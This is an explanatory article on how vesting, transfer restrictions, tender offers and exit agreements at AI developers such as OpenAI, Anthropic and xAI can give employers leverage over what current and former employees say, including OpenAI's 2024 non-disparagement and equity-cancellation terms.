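# Illiquid private-company equity as leverage over AI employees' speech

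## What AI company staff own and why they cannot freely sell it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence pay many of their employees partly in equity, an ownership-type stake in the company. While the company is private and its shares don't trade on a stock exchange, that stake is illiquid, meaning its owner cannot readily turn it into cash, because no open market exists or any sale needs the company's permission. Current and former employees can therefore hold valuable stakes and still depend on the company for access to the money. This matters for AI governance because staff are among the few people who see how a developer tests its systems and handles their risks. Someone whose savings depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it in public, though whether such holdings actually keep people quiet is a separate question.

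Roughly 5,300 employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had combined holdings worth a reported $232 billion when the company's shares began trading in November 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is about $44 million each, but individual holdings may differ greatly from the average because early employees usually receive far more equity than late ones.

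As of December 2026, Anthropic trades on Nasdaq. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have traded publicly for many years. OpenAI is still private and has moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

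### Shares, options and units

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a vote and a claim to part of any payouts or sale proceeds. Investors in a private company usually hold preferred stock, which is paid before other shares, while staff usually hold common stock or awards that can become common stock.

FINRA's *Questions Employees Should Ask About Stock Awards*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes an option as a contract that gives the employee a right to buy the employer's shares. The employee does not own the shares until they "exercise" the option by paying the price fixed in the contract. The option is worth having only if the shares are worth more than that price. Exercising 3,000 options at $20 each costs $60,000, and perhaps tax as well, before anyone has offered to buy the shares.

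*Understanding the various types of equity-based compensation awards*, a guide from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, defines a restricted stock unit (RSU) as an employer's promise to transfer stock, or its cash equivalent, after the unit has vested. The employee pays nothing for the unit and owns no share until the employer transfers the stock.

For years OpenAI used profit participation units (PPUs), contractual claims on future profits without voting rights. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, described them as essentially rights to future profits, and Sherwood News likened them to "profit interest units", an equity-like form of pay that predates OpenAI. The units reflected the company's structure, in which outside investors also bought a right to a share of profits rather than ordinary stock. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's board chair announced in *Built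 to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the company had completed a recapitalisation, or restructuring of its ownership. OpenAI now has conventional stock, whose holders share proportionally in any rise in value. PPUs became common stock, and newer grants are often RSUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI*, a brochure from Aspiriant, a wealth adviser with clients at the company.

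Aspiriant's *Planning for What's Next at Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff may hold options, RSUs, shares or a combination, depending on role and tenure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it offers shares to the public, also describes a plan to issue a special Class E stock to employees other than the co-founders. This stock is roughly the reverse of a PPU, since it carries a vote on certain limited matters but no claim to money. Class E stock can be left aside here because only equity with a money value matters as financial leverage.

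### One grant, from offer letter to cash

A hypothetical engineer joins an unlisted AI developer with an offer letter promising 4,800 RSUs over four years. The letter gives the number of units, but the binding terms are in a grant agreement and the company's equity plan, which a new hire may not read closely.

The engineer earns her units over time, which is called vesting. Many grants begin with a cliff, a period she must work before any units vest. Twelve months is the industry standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), although OpenAI cut its own cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was dropping the cliff altogether. With a 12-month cliff, the engineer has no vested units until her first anniversary, when 1,200 vest at once. After that, 100 more vest each month. If she resigns after 30 months,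 she has 3,000 vested units and the other 1,800 lapse, as unvested units ordinarily do when an employee leaves.

Suppose a former employee holds 3,000 vested RSUs and the latest share price is $200. Her units are worth $600,000 on paper, but she can't spend any of it. Many private companies deliver RSU shares only after the employee has met a service condition and the company has listed its stock or had some other event that produces cash. A year later, the company arranges a share sale at $200 and lets each former employee sell up to 1,000 shares. She has no say in the date, buyer or price, and she receives $200,000 before tax. Aspiriant notes that RSUs are often taxed as ordinary income when the cash event arrives, and that holders often have to sell some of their shares to cover the tax. She can't sell her remaining 2,000 units until the company holds another sale or lists its stock.

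### Why the holder cannot simply find a buyer

An employee could look for an outside buyer, but no exchange quotes a price for the shares and there is no ready pool of buyers. In October 2026, Anthropic stated in its registration statement that its Class A common stock had never had a public market. Brokers and online platforms do match holders of private shares with investors on the secondary market, but both law and contract restrict these sales.

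US securities law restricts the resale of employee shares only mildly. Shares issued through an employee stock plan without registration are "restricted" securities, and the holder needs an exemption to resell them publicly. *Rule 144* (2013), a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the usual exemption. The holder must wait one year if the company does not file regular reports with the SEC, as most private companies do not, or six months if it does. For options, the waiting period starts at exercise, not at grant. Executives, directors and large shareholders face further conditions on volume and disclosure, but these do not apply to an ordinary employee who has held the shares for a year.

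Even after the statutory waiting period ends, holders of restricted shares need the company's cooperation to sell them. The shares usually carry a legend, a printed notice that the holder may not resell them freely. Only the transfer agent, the firm that keeps the register of shareholders, can remove the legend, and it needs the company's consent, usually in a letter from the company's lawyers. If the company and the holder disagree, the SEC will not intervene, because it considers removal to be at the company's discretion and leaves disputes to state law.

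Contractual restrictions are tighter and have no one-year limit. OpenAI (2025) announced in July 2025 that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its prior written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. The company counts a pledge as a transfer, so employees also cannot borrow against their shares without consent. It warned that unauthorised deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", which is harsher than voiding the sale because the employee could lose the equity itself.

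Many companies add a right of first refusal. If the engineer finds someone willing to pay $180 a share, she must first offer the shares to the company, or to its existing investors, on the same terms. She still gets $180 a share if they buy, but outsiders have less reason to bid when they may lose the deal after weeks of work. These restrictions are not unique to AI companies. Most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, often with a right of first refusal attached, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026).

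### Anthropic's warning of May 2026

Anthropic first published a notice about unauthorised stock sales on February 11, 2026, the year that it listed. According to The Defiant's *Anthropic Flags Unauthorized Tokenized Shares*, the company updated the notice on May 12. In it, Anthropic (2026) explains that its bylaws restrict transfers of both preferred and common stock. A sale without board approval is "void and will not be recognized on our books and records", and the buyer gets no stockholder rights.

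The rule also covers "any interest" in the stock, a phrase aimed at indirect deals. In one common arrangement, investors buy into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to hold somebody's shares. In another, a shareholder signs a forward contract, which means taking money now and promising to hand over shares later, and the company's register doesn't change in the meantime. Anthropic bars SPVs from acquiring its stock and tells the public to assume any such offer is invalid.

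The May version listed eight firms as operating without authorisation, including Hiive and Forge Global, according to Quartz (2026). Hiive and Forge told Axios that they handle only transfers approved by the issuing company, and Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name. A later version names only Unicorns Exchange and adds that removing a firm from the list does not mean approving its investments.

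The warning probably changed little in law for Anthropic's employees, since the restriction was already in the bylaws. Axios pointed out that in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a restriction that a company imposes after someone has acquired shares needs that holder's agreement. The warning does affect buyers, because an investor who has read that the purchase may be worthless will demand a steep discount or walk away. That leaves employees with fewer informal ways to sell. How often Anthropic's board approved transfers is unknown, and the company declined to tell Axios whether it approved any. The notice does not mention employees' speech. Its stated purpose is to protect people from invalid transfers and fraud, and it is not evidence that Anthropic ever refused a sale because of something the holder had said.

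### Tender offers, repurchase rights and exit agreements

Since private sales are so hard, the main route to cash before a listing is the tender offer, an organised sale at a set price and for a limited time. *What Is a Tender Offer?*, a guide from NASPP, an association of share-plan professionals, explains that the buyer may be the company itself or one or more outside investors, and that the company stays private throughout. The company or the buyer sets the conditions. Fortune (2024) reported that when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share for OpenAI staff equity in December 2024, only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell. Aspiriant warns OpenAI employees that they may have only a few weeks to decide whether to sell.

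A repurchase right is a contract term that lets the company buy back an employee's equity whether or not the employee wants to sell. How much the employee loses depends almost entirely on the price. If the company must pay the current $200 for the engineer's shares, she loses only their future growth. If the contract lets it pay a nominal sum, the effect is close to forfeiture, the loss of equity without payment when a stated event occurs.

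Two further terms usually come up when an employee leaves. A general release is a signed waiver of legal claims against the employer, such as claims for unpaid wages or discrimination. It does not by itself restrict what the person may say. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully. A company can use the two as leverage over speech by making equity conditional on signing a release that includes a non-disparagement clause, as OpenAI once did with departing staff's vested units.

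### Where the company has discretion

An employer can have a say over staff equity at four points. The contract determines how much, and the table shows the case where the employer has the most say.

| Point | What the company may decide | What the holder may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting | Whether to keep the person employed until the next vesting date | Unvested equity |
| Cancellation or repurchase | Whether to invoke a term that ends ownership of vested equity, and sometimes at what price | Vested equity, or its future growth |
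| Access to sales | Whether to hold a tender offer, who may join and how much each person may sell | Cash for now; ownership continues |
| Permission to transfer or give away | Whether to approve a private sale, a pledge or a gift | Other uses of the equity; ownership continues |

Dismissal and cancellation take equity away, while exclusion from a tender offer or refusal of a transfer leaves the holder with the shares but without the money from a sale. The second kind of harm is smaller if a listing follows within months, but with no listing in sight, the holder bears the risk that the price collapses before they can sell. Exclusion is also harder to contest. A person whose vested shares are cancelled can ask a court whether the contract allowed it, but a person left out of a sale may have no contract claim, because the company may never have promised anyone a sale.

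Transfer restrictions can matter a great deal even to employees who don't want the money for themselves. Some AI employees intend to donate much of their wealth, and Aspiriant describes a benefit under which Anthropic matches eligible employees' donations of equity. A gift is a transfer, so on the plain wording of Anthropic's notice it needs board approval like any other.

### Power, threat and use

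A power is something the contract allows the company to do. A threat is a message from someone who can speak for the company that it may use the power if the employee does or fails to do a certain thing. The company uses the power when it cancels the units, refuses the transfer or leaves the person out of the sale.

Contracts and bylaws prove that a company has a power, and letters, emails or testimony prove that it threatened to use that power. Proving that the company used it against a critic requires a record of the act and some evidence of the reason, because a company may exclude a former employee from a tender offer under a length-of-service rule unrelated to anything she said.

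The transfer notices illustrate the difference between having a power, threatening to use it, and using it. OpenAI and Anthropic could both refuse to recognise a sale. OpenAI also threatened to "vigorously enforce" its restrictions, though against unauthorised dealing, not critics. Axios judged Anthropic unlikely to enforce its restrictions much, since a dispute over who owned which shares could have delayed its listing.

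A company's power over its employees' equity can influence them without any threat, provided they know about it. An engineer who has read the relevant clause in her equity plan may keep quiet without being threatened, and there will be no letter or cancelled grant to show why. If she hasn't read the plan, the clause won't affect what she says until somebody points it out, which may not happen until the day she resigns.

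## Vesting: what an employee loses by leaving or being dismissed

An employee who resigns or is dismissed normally loses her unvested equity without payment. The size of the loss depends on how much of the grant has yet to vest and how close she is to the next vesting date.

### What a dismissal costs at each date

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example starts work on March 1, 2025, with a four-year grant of 4,800 RSUs that has a 12-month cliff and then vests monthly. For simplicity, the share price stays at $200.

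| Date | Vested units | Unvested units | Value of unvested units |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2025 | 0 | 4,800 | $960,000 |
| February 22, 2026 | 0 | 4,800 | $960,000 |
| March 1, 2026 | 1,200 | 3,600 | $720,000 |
| March 1, 2027 | 2,400 | 2,400 | $480,000 |
| February 22, 2028 | 3,500 | 1,300 | $260,000 |
| March 1, 2028 | 3,600 | 1,200 | $240,000 |
| March 1, 2029 | 4,800 | 0 | $0 |

If the company dismisses her on February 22, 2026, after 51 weeks of work, she leaves with no equity. One more week would have earned her 1,200 units worth $240,000. If the company dismisses her on February 22, 2028, a week before her next vesting date, she loses only 100 units, or $20,000, because by then her units vest monthly. If they vested quarterly, she would lose up to 300 units, or $60,000.

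She also loses the units she would have earned by staying. On February 22, 2028, those are worth another $240,000, but she would have had to work 12 more months for them, and she can now spend those months working for someone else. Her loss is therefore the difference between her old pay and her new pay, which can be large if the share price has risen since the grant. If the shares were worth $50 when she joined, the company promised her $60,000 of equity a year. At $200 a share, the same units are worth $240,000 a year, so a new employer that offers her $60,000 of equity a year leaves her $180,000 a year worse off.

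After four years of service, an employee may still have a lot of unvested equity to lose. Companies often give people they want to keep further grants, each with its own vesting schedule.

### Schedules at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's removal of its cliff in December 2025 greatly reduces what a new hire loses if she is dismissed early. If the engineer had vested monthly from her first day, she would have had 1,100 units by February 22, 2026, and being dismissed that day would have cost her $20,000 for the missing week instead of $240,000. She would still have lost the rest of her grant, because OpenAI removed only the initial waiting period and the rest of the grant still vests over time.

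Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic four months after joining, said the company requires six months' service before any stock vests (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). That is a former employee's account, not a published company policy. Bloomberg Law, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in the summer of 2025 xAI made "a similar change" to the one OpenAI made. That phrase doesn't specify whether xAI shortened its cliff or removed it, and its terms may have changed again since SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. The four-year schedule in the example is typical of startups, but schedules at the three companies may be shorter or longer.

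An employer can also bring a vesting date forward. In April 2026, SpaceX told employees that shares due to vest in May would vest in April instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). The company was about to go public, and employees were worried about how much stock they could sell. Postponing a date is harder because the grant agreement is a contract, and the company usually needs the holder's consent to make its terms worse.

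### Options that lapse after departure

An employee can also lose vested options. She commonly has 90 days after her departure to exercise them, and any left unexercised lapse.

The deadline comes from US tax law. Many startups grant incentive stock options. The holder owes no ordinary income tax when she exercises them, and if she keeps the shares long enough, she pays the lower capital gains rate on her profit. Under section 422 of the Internal Revenue Code, she generally keeps these tax benefits only if she exercises within three months of leaving. Many companies therefore set a similar deadline for the option itself, although the law allows them to give former employees years to exercise. Former employees who are given longer and wait more than three months keep the option, but when they exercise they owe ordinary income tax on the difference between the exercise price and the shares'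 value.

Suppose the engineer holds the 3,000 options from the earlier example, all vested, which cost $60,000 to exercise, and the shares are worth $200 each. If she exercises them, her paper gain of $540,000 counts towards the alternative minimum tax, a separate calculation that sets a minimum tax bill for some people. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026) mentions that the company's staff might owe this tax. On a typical engineer's salary, it could add more than $100,000 to her tax bill for the year. She would then be spending more than $160,000 on shares she may be unable to sell. If she can't raise the money to exercise, she loses the whole $540,000.

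The problem affects some AI staff more than others. According to Aspiriant, OpenAI's PPUs did not need to be exercised. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) reports that Anthropic has granted hundreds of thousands of options and RSUs through its Dublin operation alone. A stock market listing makes it easier to judge what an option is worth and, once the holder is free to sell, to pay for exercising it.

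A short exercise deadline also gives the company something to bargain with. It can offer a departing employee more time to exercise, or early vesting of some units, in return for a non-disparagement clause. If she refuses, she loses half a million dollars, but her lawyer may find it hard to call that a penalty because the company has only kept to the original terms.

### RSUs that need a listing as well as service

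A departing employee does not have to pay for her RSUs, but at private companies they often vest only after both a period of service and a sale or public listing of the company. Advisers call this "double-trigger" vesting.

The second condition protects staff from a tax bill they can't pay. If the engineer received 1,200 shares on March 1, 2026, she would owe income tax on $240,000 but have no market in which to sell the shares. Waiting for a sale or listing delays the tax until she can sell shares to pay it. OpenAI's RSUs seem to work this way, given when Aspiriant expects the tax to fall due.

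The drawback is that these grants usually expire, often after seven years. If the company is still private when the engineer's units expire on March 1, 2032, she gets nothing for them, even if she completed all four years of service. Expiry alone gives the company little leverage over one critic, because a late listing hurts every holder whose units are about to expire. The company has more leverage if it can extend the date for some people and not for others.

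Grant agreements also differ on what an employee keeps if she leaves before the listing. Many let her keep the units for which she has completed the required service. A harsher agreement requires her to be working for the company on the day it lists. Under those terms, if the company dismissed her on February 22, 2028, and listed a week later, she would lose all 4,800 units, including 3,500 she had earned through service. Two employees with the same vesting schedule can therefore face very different risks, and the offer letter may not show which kind of agreement they have.

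### Why dismissal is the easiest lever

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default. The employer may dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal, such as retaliation for certain kinds of whistleblowing. Irish law generally requires fair grounds for dismissing anyone with a year's service, so Anthropic's staff in Dublin have more protection than their colleagues in San Francisco.

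At-will employment makes unvested equity the easiest kind to use against a critic. A company can end an employee's unvested equity just by dismissing her, whereas canceling vested shares requires a contract term that a court can examine. No one has to make a decision about the equity or mention it in writing. No one has to threaten her either, since she can look up her own vesting dates.

An employee who believes the company dismissed her for speaking up has to prove the motive, and a current lawsuit shows what such a claim may rest on. Devin Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in April 2024 and won a promotion that December. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers in a California court, alleges that he repeatedly warned about the safety of Grok, the company's chatbot, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him "AI safety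 is useless." Kim planned to present his concerns to the company's leaders in the week of September 15, 2025. Ba dismissed him on the 15th, in a meeting where, Kim alleges, Ba made and then withdrew a series of false accusations.

Kim's lawyers argue that the changing accusations reveal the real motive. That inference is reasonable if the meeting went as he describes, and the timing also supports his case. But a manager who had already decided to dismiss someone for poor work might also do it before a big presentation and explain it badly. Kim himself alleges that Elon Musk, who ran the company, wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. If so, the motive may have been one manager's and not the company's. No court has tested any of this yet. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither xAI nor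 SpaceX immediately responded to a request for comment.

The case is not evidence that xAI used equity against a critic. In their opening summary, Kim's lawyers attribute the dismissal to his safety work and don't mention equity. He had also worked at xAI for 17 months, longer than a standard 12-month vesting cliff.

Proving that an employer timed a dismissal to stop equity from vesting would be harder still. A dismissal in the last week of a 12-month cliff looks suspicious, but with monthly vesting, every dismissal falls within a month of a vesting date, so its timing is almost no evidence of intent. Shorter cliffs and more frequent vesting reduce the loss from an ill-timed dismissal, but they also make deliberate timing harder to detect.

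### The employer's case for vesting

Employers have a good explanation for vesting that has nothing to do with speech, which is that they want people to stay. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, a post from a company that manages equity records for startups, describes the one-year cliff as a retention mechanism that tech startups have used for decades, and notes that without it a new hire can leave after six months with a considerable sum. The same rules usually apply to a loyal employee and a critic. Employers can also fairly argue that unvested equity is pay for work not yet done. On this view, if the engineer leaves after two years, she keeps half the grant because she has done half the work.

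This is a convincing answer to the claim that companies designed vesting to silence staff. It is a weaker defence of what happens after a dismissal, because a company that dismisses someone is not trying to retain her. The company could let her keep equity in proportion to the time she had worked, which would give the engineer about 1,177 units on February 22, 2026, instead of none. People who resigned would still lose everything unvested, so the incentive to stay would remain. An employer might reply that the cliff is also a trial period that keeps bad hires from becoming shareholders. That is a fair reason to give nothing to someone dismissed after three weeks, but a weak reason to give nothing to someone dismissed after 51 weeks.

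A vesting schedule that applies to everyone can still give the company leverage, because the company chooses whom to dismiss. OpenAI has acknowledged that the prospect of losing equity can affect how people behave. It dropped its vesting cliff so that new employees could take risks "without fear of being let go before accessing their first chunk of equity," as Nusca reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), quoting The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was probably thinking of ambitious projects, not public criticism, but an employee who is afraid to try a risky experiment before her equity vests has at least as much reason to avoid a public dispute with her employer. OpenAI made the change during fierce competition for researchers, and it could bring back a cliff for later hires when recruiting gets easier.

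A company can use dismissal to control an employee only once. After the engineer has lost her unvested units, they give her no further reason to keep quiet, and she may have a grievance. An employee who has already decided to quit gives them up anyway. Unvested equity therefore discourages criticism mainly from people who still work at the company and want to stay, though they also have the most current knowledge of its systems. To put financial pressure on someone who has left, a company needs some power over the equity she has already earned.

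## Cancelling or buying back equity that has already vested

A company can threaten a former employee's vested equity if the contract lets it cancel the equity or buy it back. OpenAI's contracts for its profit participation units (PPUs) allowed both, and they are unusually well documented because former employees leaked them. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later, a second report by Piper in Vox reproduced the main documents.

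The most important document is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was part of the structure that held staff equity, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the agreement on the company's behalf.

### What the units gave their holders

The front page of the Aestas agreement warns that the company may never make a profit and is not obliged to. OpenAI could spend all its cash on research. Until there were profits, a unit was worth whatever an approved buyer would pay for it.

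OpenAI also capped the profits that its backers could receive. For the first investors, any profit above 100 times their original stake would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and in 2021 Altman put the multiple in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. It is less clear how the cap applied to staff. One figure that circulated was ten times a grant's original value, which would have limited a $2 million grant to $20 million, but it does not appear in the published pages of the Aestas agreement. A cap does little to reduce a company's leverage because the price buyers offer already reflects it, so an employee who could have sold a unit for $200 still loses $200 if the company cancels it.

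An employee who left became an "assignee", someone who keeps a claim to money but has no vote, no part in running the company and no right to see its books. Once a year she could pay an independent accounting firm to check that she had received the payouts due to her, but the firm could not show her the accounts. If OpenAI put a value on her units, she would have had little information to help her dispute it.

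### The release-or-cancel clause

The Aestas agreement gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release. If she didn't sign, her units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". This applied to vested units, since another clause already cancelled the unvested ones when she left.

Cancellation was automatic under this clause, so nobody at OpenAI had to decide to punish anyone. It took effect from the day she left, and she would have had to repay any profits she had received on the units since then.

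A separate clause let OpenAI cancel an employee's vested units, whether or not she had signed, if it removed her as a holder for "Cause" or because it had decided in good faith that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this power as covering any employee the company dismissed. The text is narrower, because the end of employment is a separate ground for removal that does not trigger the power. Still, a company could sincerely believe that a prominent critic's continued ownership was against its interests.

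### How a promise not to criticise got into the release

The agreement required a new hire to one day sign a "general release" that was "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". She could reasonably expect a general release to contain only a waiver of claims, but the agreement did not limit it to that. It protected a few of her rights, such as the right to sue over things the company did after she left, and otherwise let OpenAI choose the text. OpenAI could do so years after she accepted the condition, when she had already done the work that earned her the units.

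In the release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff, the employee waived her claims, including any for retaliation or whistleblowing. She also promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm the reputation of OpenAI or its officers, directors, employees or investors. The promise had no end date and covered true statements as well as false ones. She could still give information to government agencies, obey court orders and exercise her legal right to act together with co-workers.

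The release required her to keep its terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI proved that she had broken her promises, it could recover her equity and its legal fees. She could therefore still lose the equity by criticising the company years after she signed.

In return, the employee received only the units she had already earned. Employers often ask departing staff for a release, but they usually offer severance pay in exchange, so someone who refuses loses only that pay. At OpenAI, refusing could cost an employee most of her pay for several years' work. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

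The deadlines added to the pressure. The Aestas agreement gave an employee 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void if she didn't sign it within seven. After that she would have needed a new release from OpenAI to save her units. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days.

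An employee could have argued that OpenAI was asking for more than the contract allowed, because the contract referred to a release of claims, which doesn't include a promise not to criticise the company. A court might have agreed, but to find out, she would probably have had to refuse to sign the release and risk losing her units.

### What OpenAI threatened and what it did

In its separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a representative warned by email that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Another refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. In the documents it sent him next, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future share sales rather than to cancel his units. According to Vox, most former employees gave in.

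OpenAI says it never carried out the threat to cancel units. On May 18, 2024, the day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and never would over a refusal to sign. The company later said it had not cancelled vested equity even when people did not sign. None of the published documents contradicts this.

An employee who refused to sign could not easily tell whether OpenAI had cancelled their equity or only threatened to. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left without signing, said publicly that he had given up a large sum. Under the Aestas agreement, he would have lost his units automatically after 60 days. OpenAI's statement implies that it never removed them. He and OpenAI could both be honest if the company left the units on its books without telling him. It was only after the Vox reports that OpenAI promised to contact former staff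 and confirm that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so.

A threat can work without being carried out. If every departing employee signs, the company has no reason to cancel anyone's units, so there will be no cancellations whether or not it meant the threat. Employees could not easily tell whether the company meant it, partly because those who had signed had promised not to discuss the terms.

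Employees also had far more to lose by refusing than they seemed to lose by signing. Suppose an engineer has $600,000 of vested units and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company will cancel them if she refuses to sign. Refusing has an expected cost of $60,000. Signing costs her nothing that day, and she may never want to criticise the company in public. The number who signed is therefore weak evidence of how many the agreement silenced. Some had probably never planned to speak, and some may have treated the release as routine paperwork.

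The reports caused a wider scandal because they followed the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, although his signature was on the Aestas agreement. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor. Altman's signature makes him responsible for what the agreement allowed, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

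### Repurchase at "fair market value"

A former employee who had signed the release could still lose her units through a repurchase. The Aestas agreement let the company buy out any former employee "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to the "Fair Market Value" of the units.

Some employees feared that this value might be zero. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that employees had to send the US tax authority a form listing the units' fair market value as $0 each time they received units. A share of future profits is commonly treated as worth nothing for tax purposes on the day of the grant, because the holder would receive nothing if the company closed that day. It would be hard to defend the same figure years later, when investors were paying millions of dollars for employees' units.

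A value well below the market price was a more realistic danger. The published pages of the Aestas agreement don't define fair market value or say who sets it. Private companies usually set such values themselves or hire an appraiser. An appraisal can be well below what investors are paying, for example because the holder has no control over the company and can't sell freely.

OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity "or required a repurchase at $0". That statement doesn't rule out a forced repurchase at a higher price, but CNBC reported no example of one.

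Companies have ordinary reasons to want a repurchase right. The Aestas agreement barred transfers that would give the company more than 2,000 holders of record, a number at which US law can require a private company to start publishing financial reports. Buying out former employees keeps the number of holders down. It also stops people who have joined a competitor from remaining owners. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over repurchases. These purposes don't require the power to buy out any former employee at any time for any reason.

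### Market value, cost and zero

Suppose the engineer has exercised her 3,000 options at $20 each, and the company buys back the shares against her will when they are worth $200 each. The last column shows the difference between the cash she received and what the shares would have been worth if the price had later risen to $400.

| Repurchase price | She receives | Immediate loss | Shortfall if the price reaches $400 |
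|---|---|---|---|
| Market price ($200) | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Low appraisal ($120) | $360,000 | $240,000 | $840,000 |
| Her cost ($20) | $60,000 | $540,000 | $1,140,000 |
| Zero | $0 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |

If the company repurchases the engineer's shares at cost, she gets her money back but loses the whole gain that made the options worth having. For an employee who paid nothing for her equity, as is usual with RSUs and was the case with OpenAI's units, the cost is zero, so a contract that sets the repurchase price at "the original purchase price" may entitle her to nothing.

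Repurchase at the market price is much milder. The engineer gets cash, which many holders of illiquid shares badly want, and if the price later falls, she is better off than those who kept their shares. But she has no say in the timing, which can matter more than the price in a fast-growing company. In 2023, OpenAI staff sold units at a price that valued the company at about $27 billion, according to The Information. By October 2024, investors valued it at $157 billion, almost six times as much. The value of each unit probably rose by less, because the company had taken in new investors. Even so, a former employee bought out at a fair price in 2023 would have missed most of that gain.

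Repurchase at market price is also a weaker threat than cancellation, because a critic who wants cash or expects the price to fall might welcome it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of the terms in 2024

OpenAI gave up these powers in stages. Its first reply to Piper promised only that it would not cancel vested equity if people refused to sign. By May 22 it had said that it "never will take away vested equity" and promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made a similar promise in return.

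These statements did not mention repurchase at fair market value. In late May, a former employee wrote to ask whether OpenAI would ever force people to sell on those terms, and he told CNBC in June that he hadn't received an answer. Later that month, OpenAI promised all its shareholders in writing that it would not enforce any such provision and would revise its documents, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also loosened the rules on who could sell in tender offers.

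Deleting a clause protects equity holders better than promising not to enforce it, because future managers might try to break the promise if the clause stays in the contract. In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other provisions that could penalise employees who raised concerns in public. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever employees had or hadn't signed, and that it had updated the relevant documents.

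In its public statements, OpenAI did not specifically mention its separate power to cancel the units of people whose membership it considered harmful. Its promise never to take away vested equity is broad enough to cover that power, unlike its earlier promise about people who refused to sign.

### What became of the units

PPUs became common stock in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) describes how the company's for-profit arm changed from a limited liability company into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public mission. According to OpenAI, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft together held 47% of the new company when the restructuring closed.

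The profit caps disappeared, as Transformer reported. Staff gained little control over the company, because only the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, can appoint directors.

Converting PPUs into ordinary stock does not in itself protect a former employee from cancellation or a forced repurchase. A corporation can put a repurchase right, or a duty to sign a release, into its bylaws or the agreement under which an employee receives her shares. OpenAI's 2024 promises referred to "vested equity" and "employee equity documents", not only to PPUs, so their wording also fits the new stock. An employee has to read her grant agreement to find out whether it gives her the same protection and whether she must sign anything after she leaves.

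## Company-run share sales and who is allowed to take part

OpenAI promised in 2024 never to take away vested equity, but that promise didn't guarantee that holders could sell it. They still depended on tender offers, and OpenAI decided who could take part.

### How a tender offer works

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples has left her company with 3,000 vested shares. She can sell any of them in a tender offer only if the company decides to hold one and finds a buyer, and it usually has no duty to do either. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had told employees it would try to hold a sale about once a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing.

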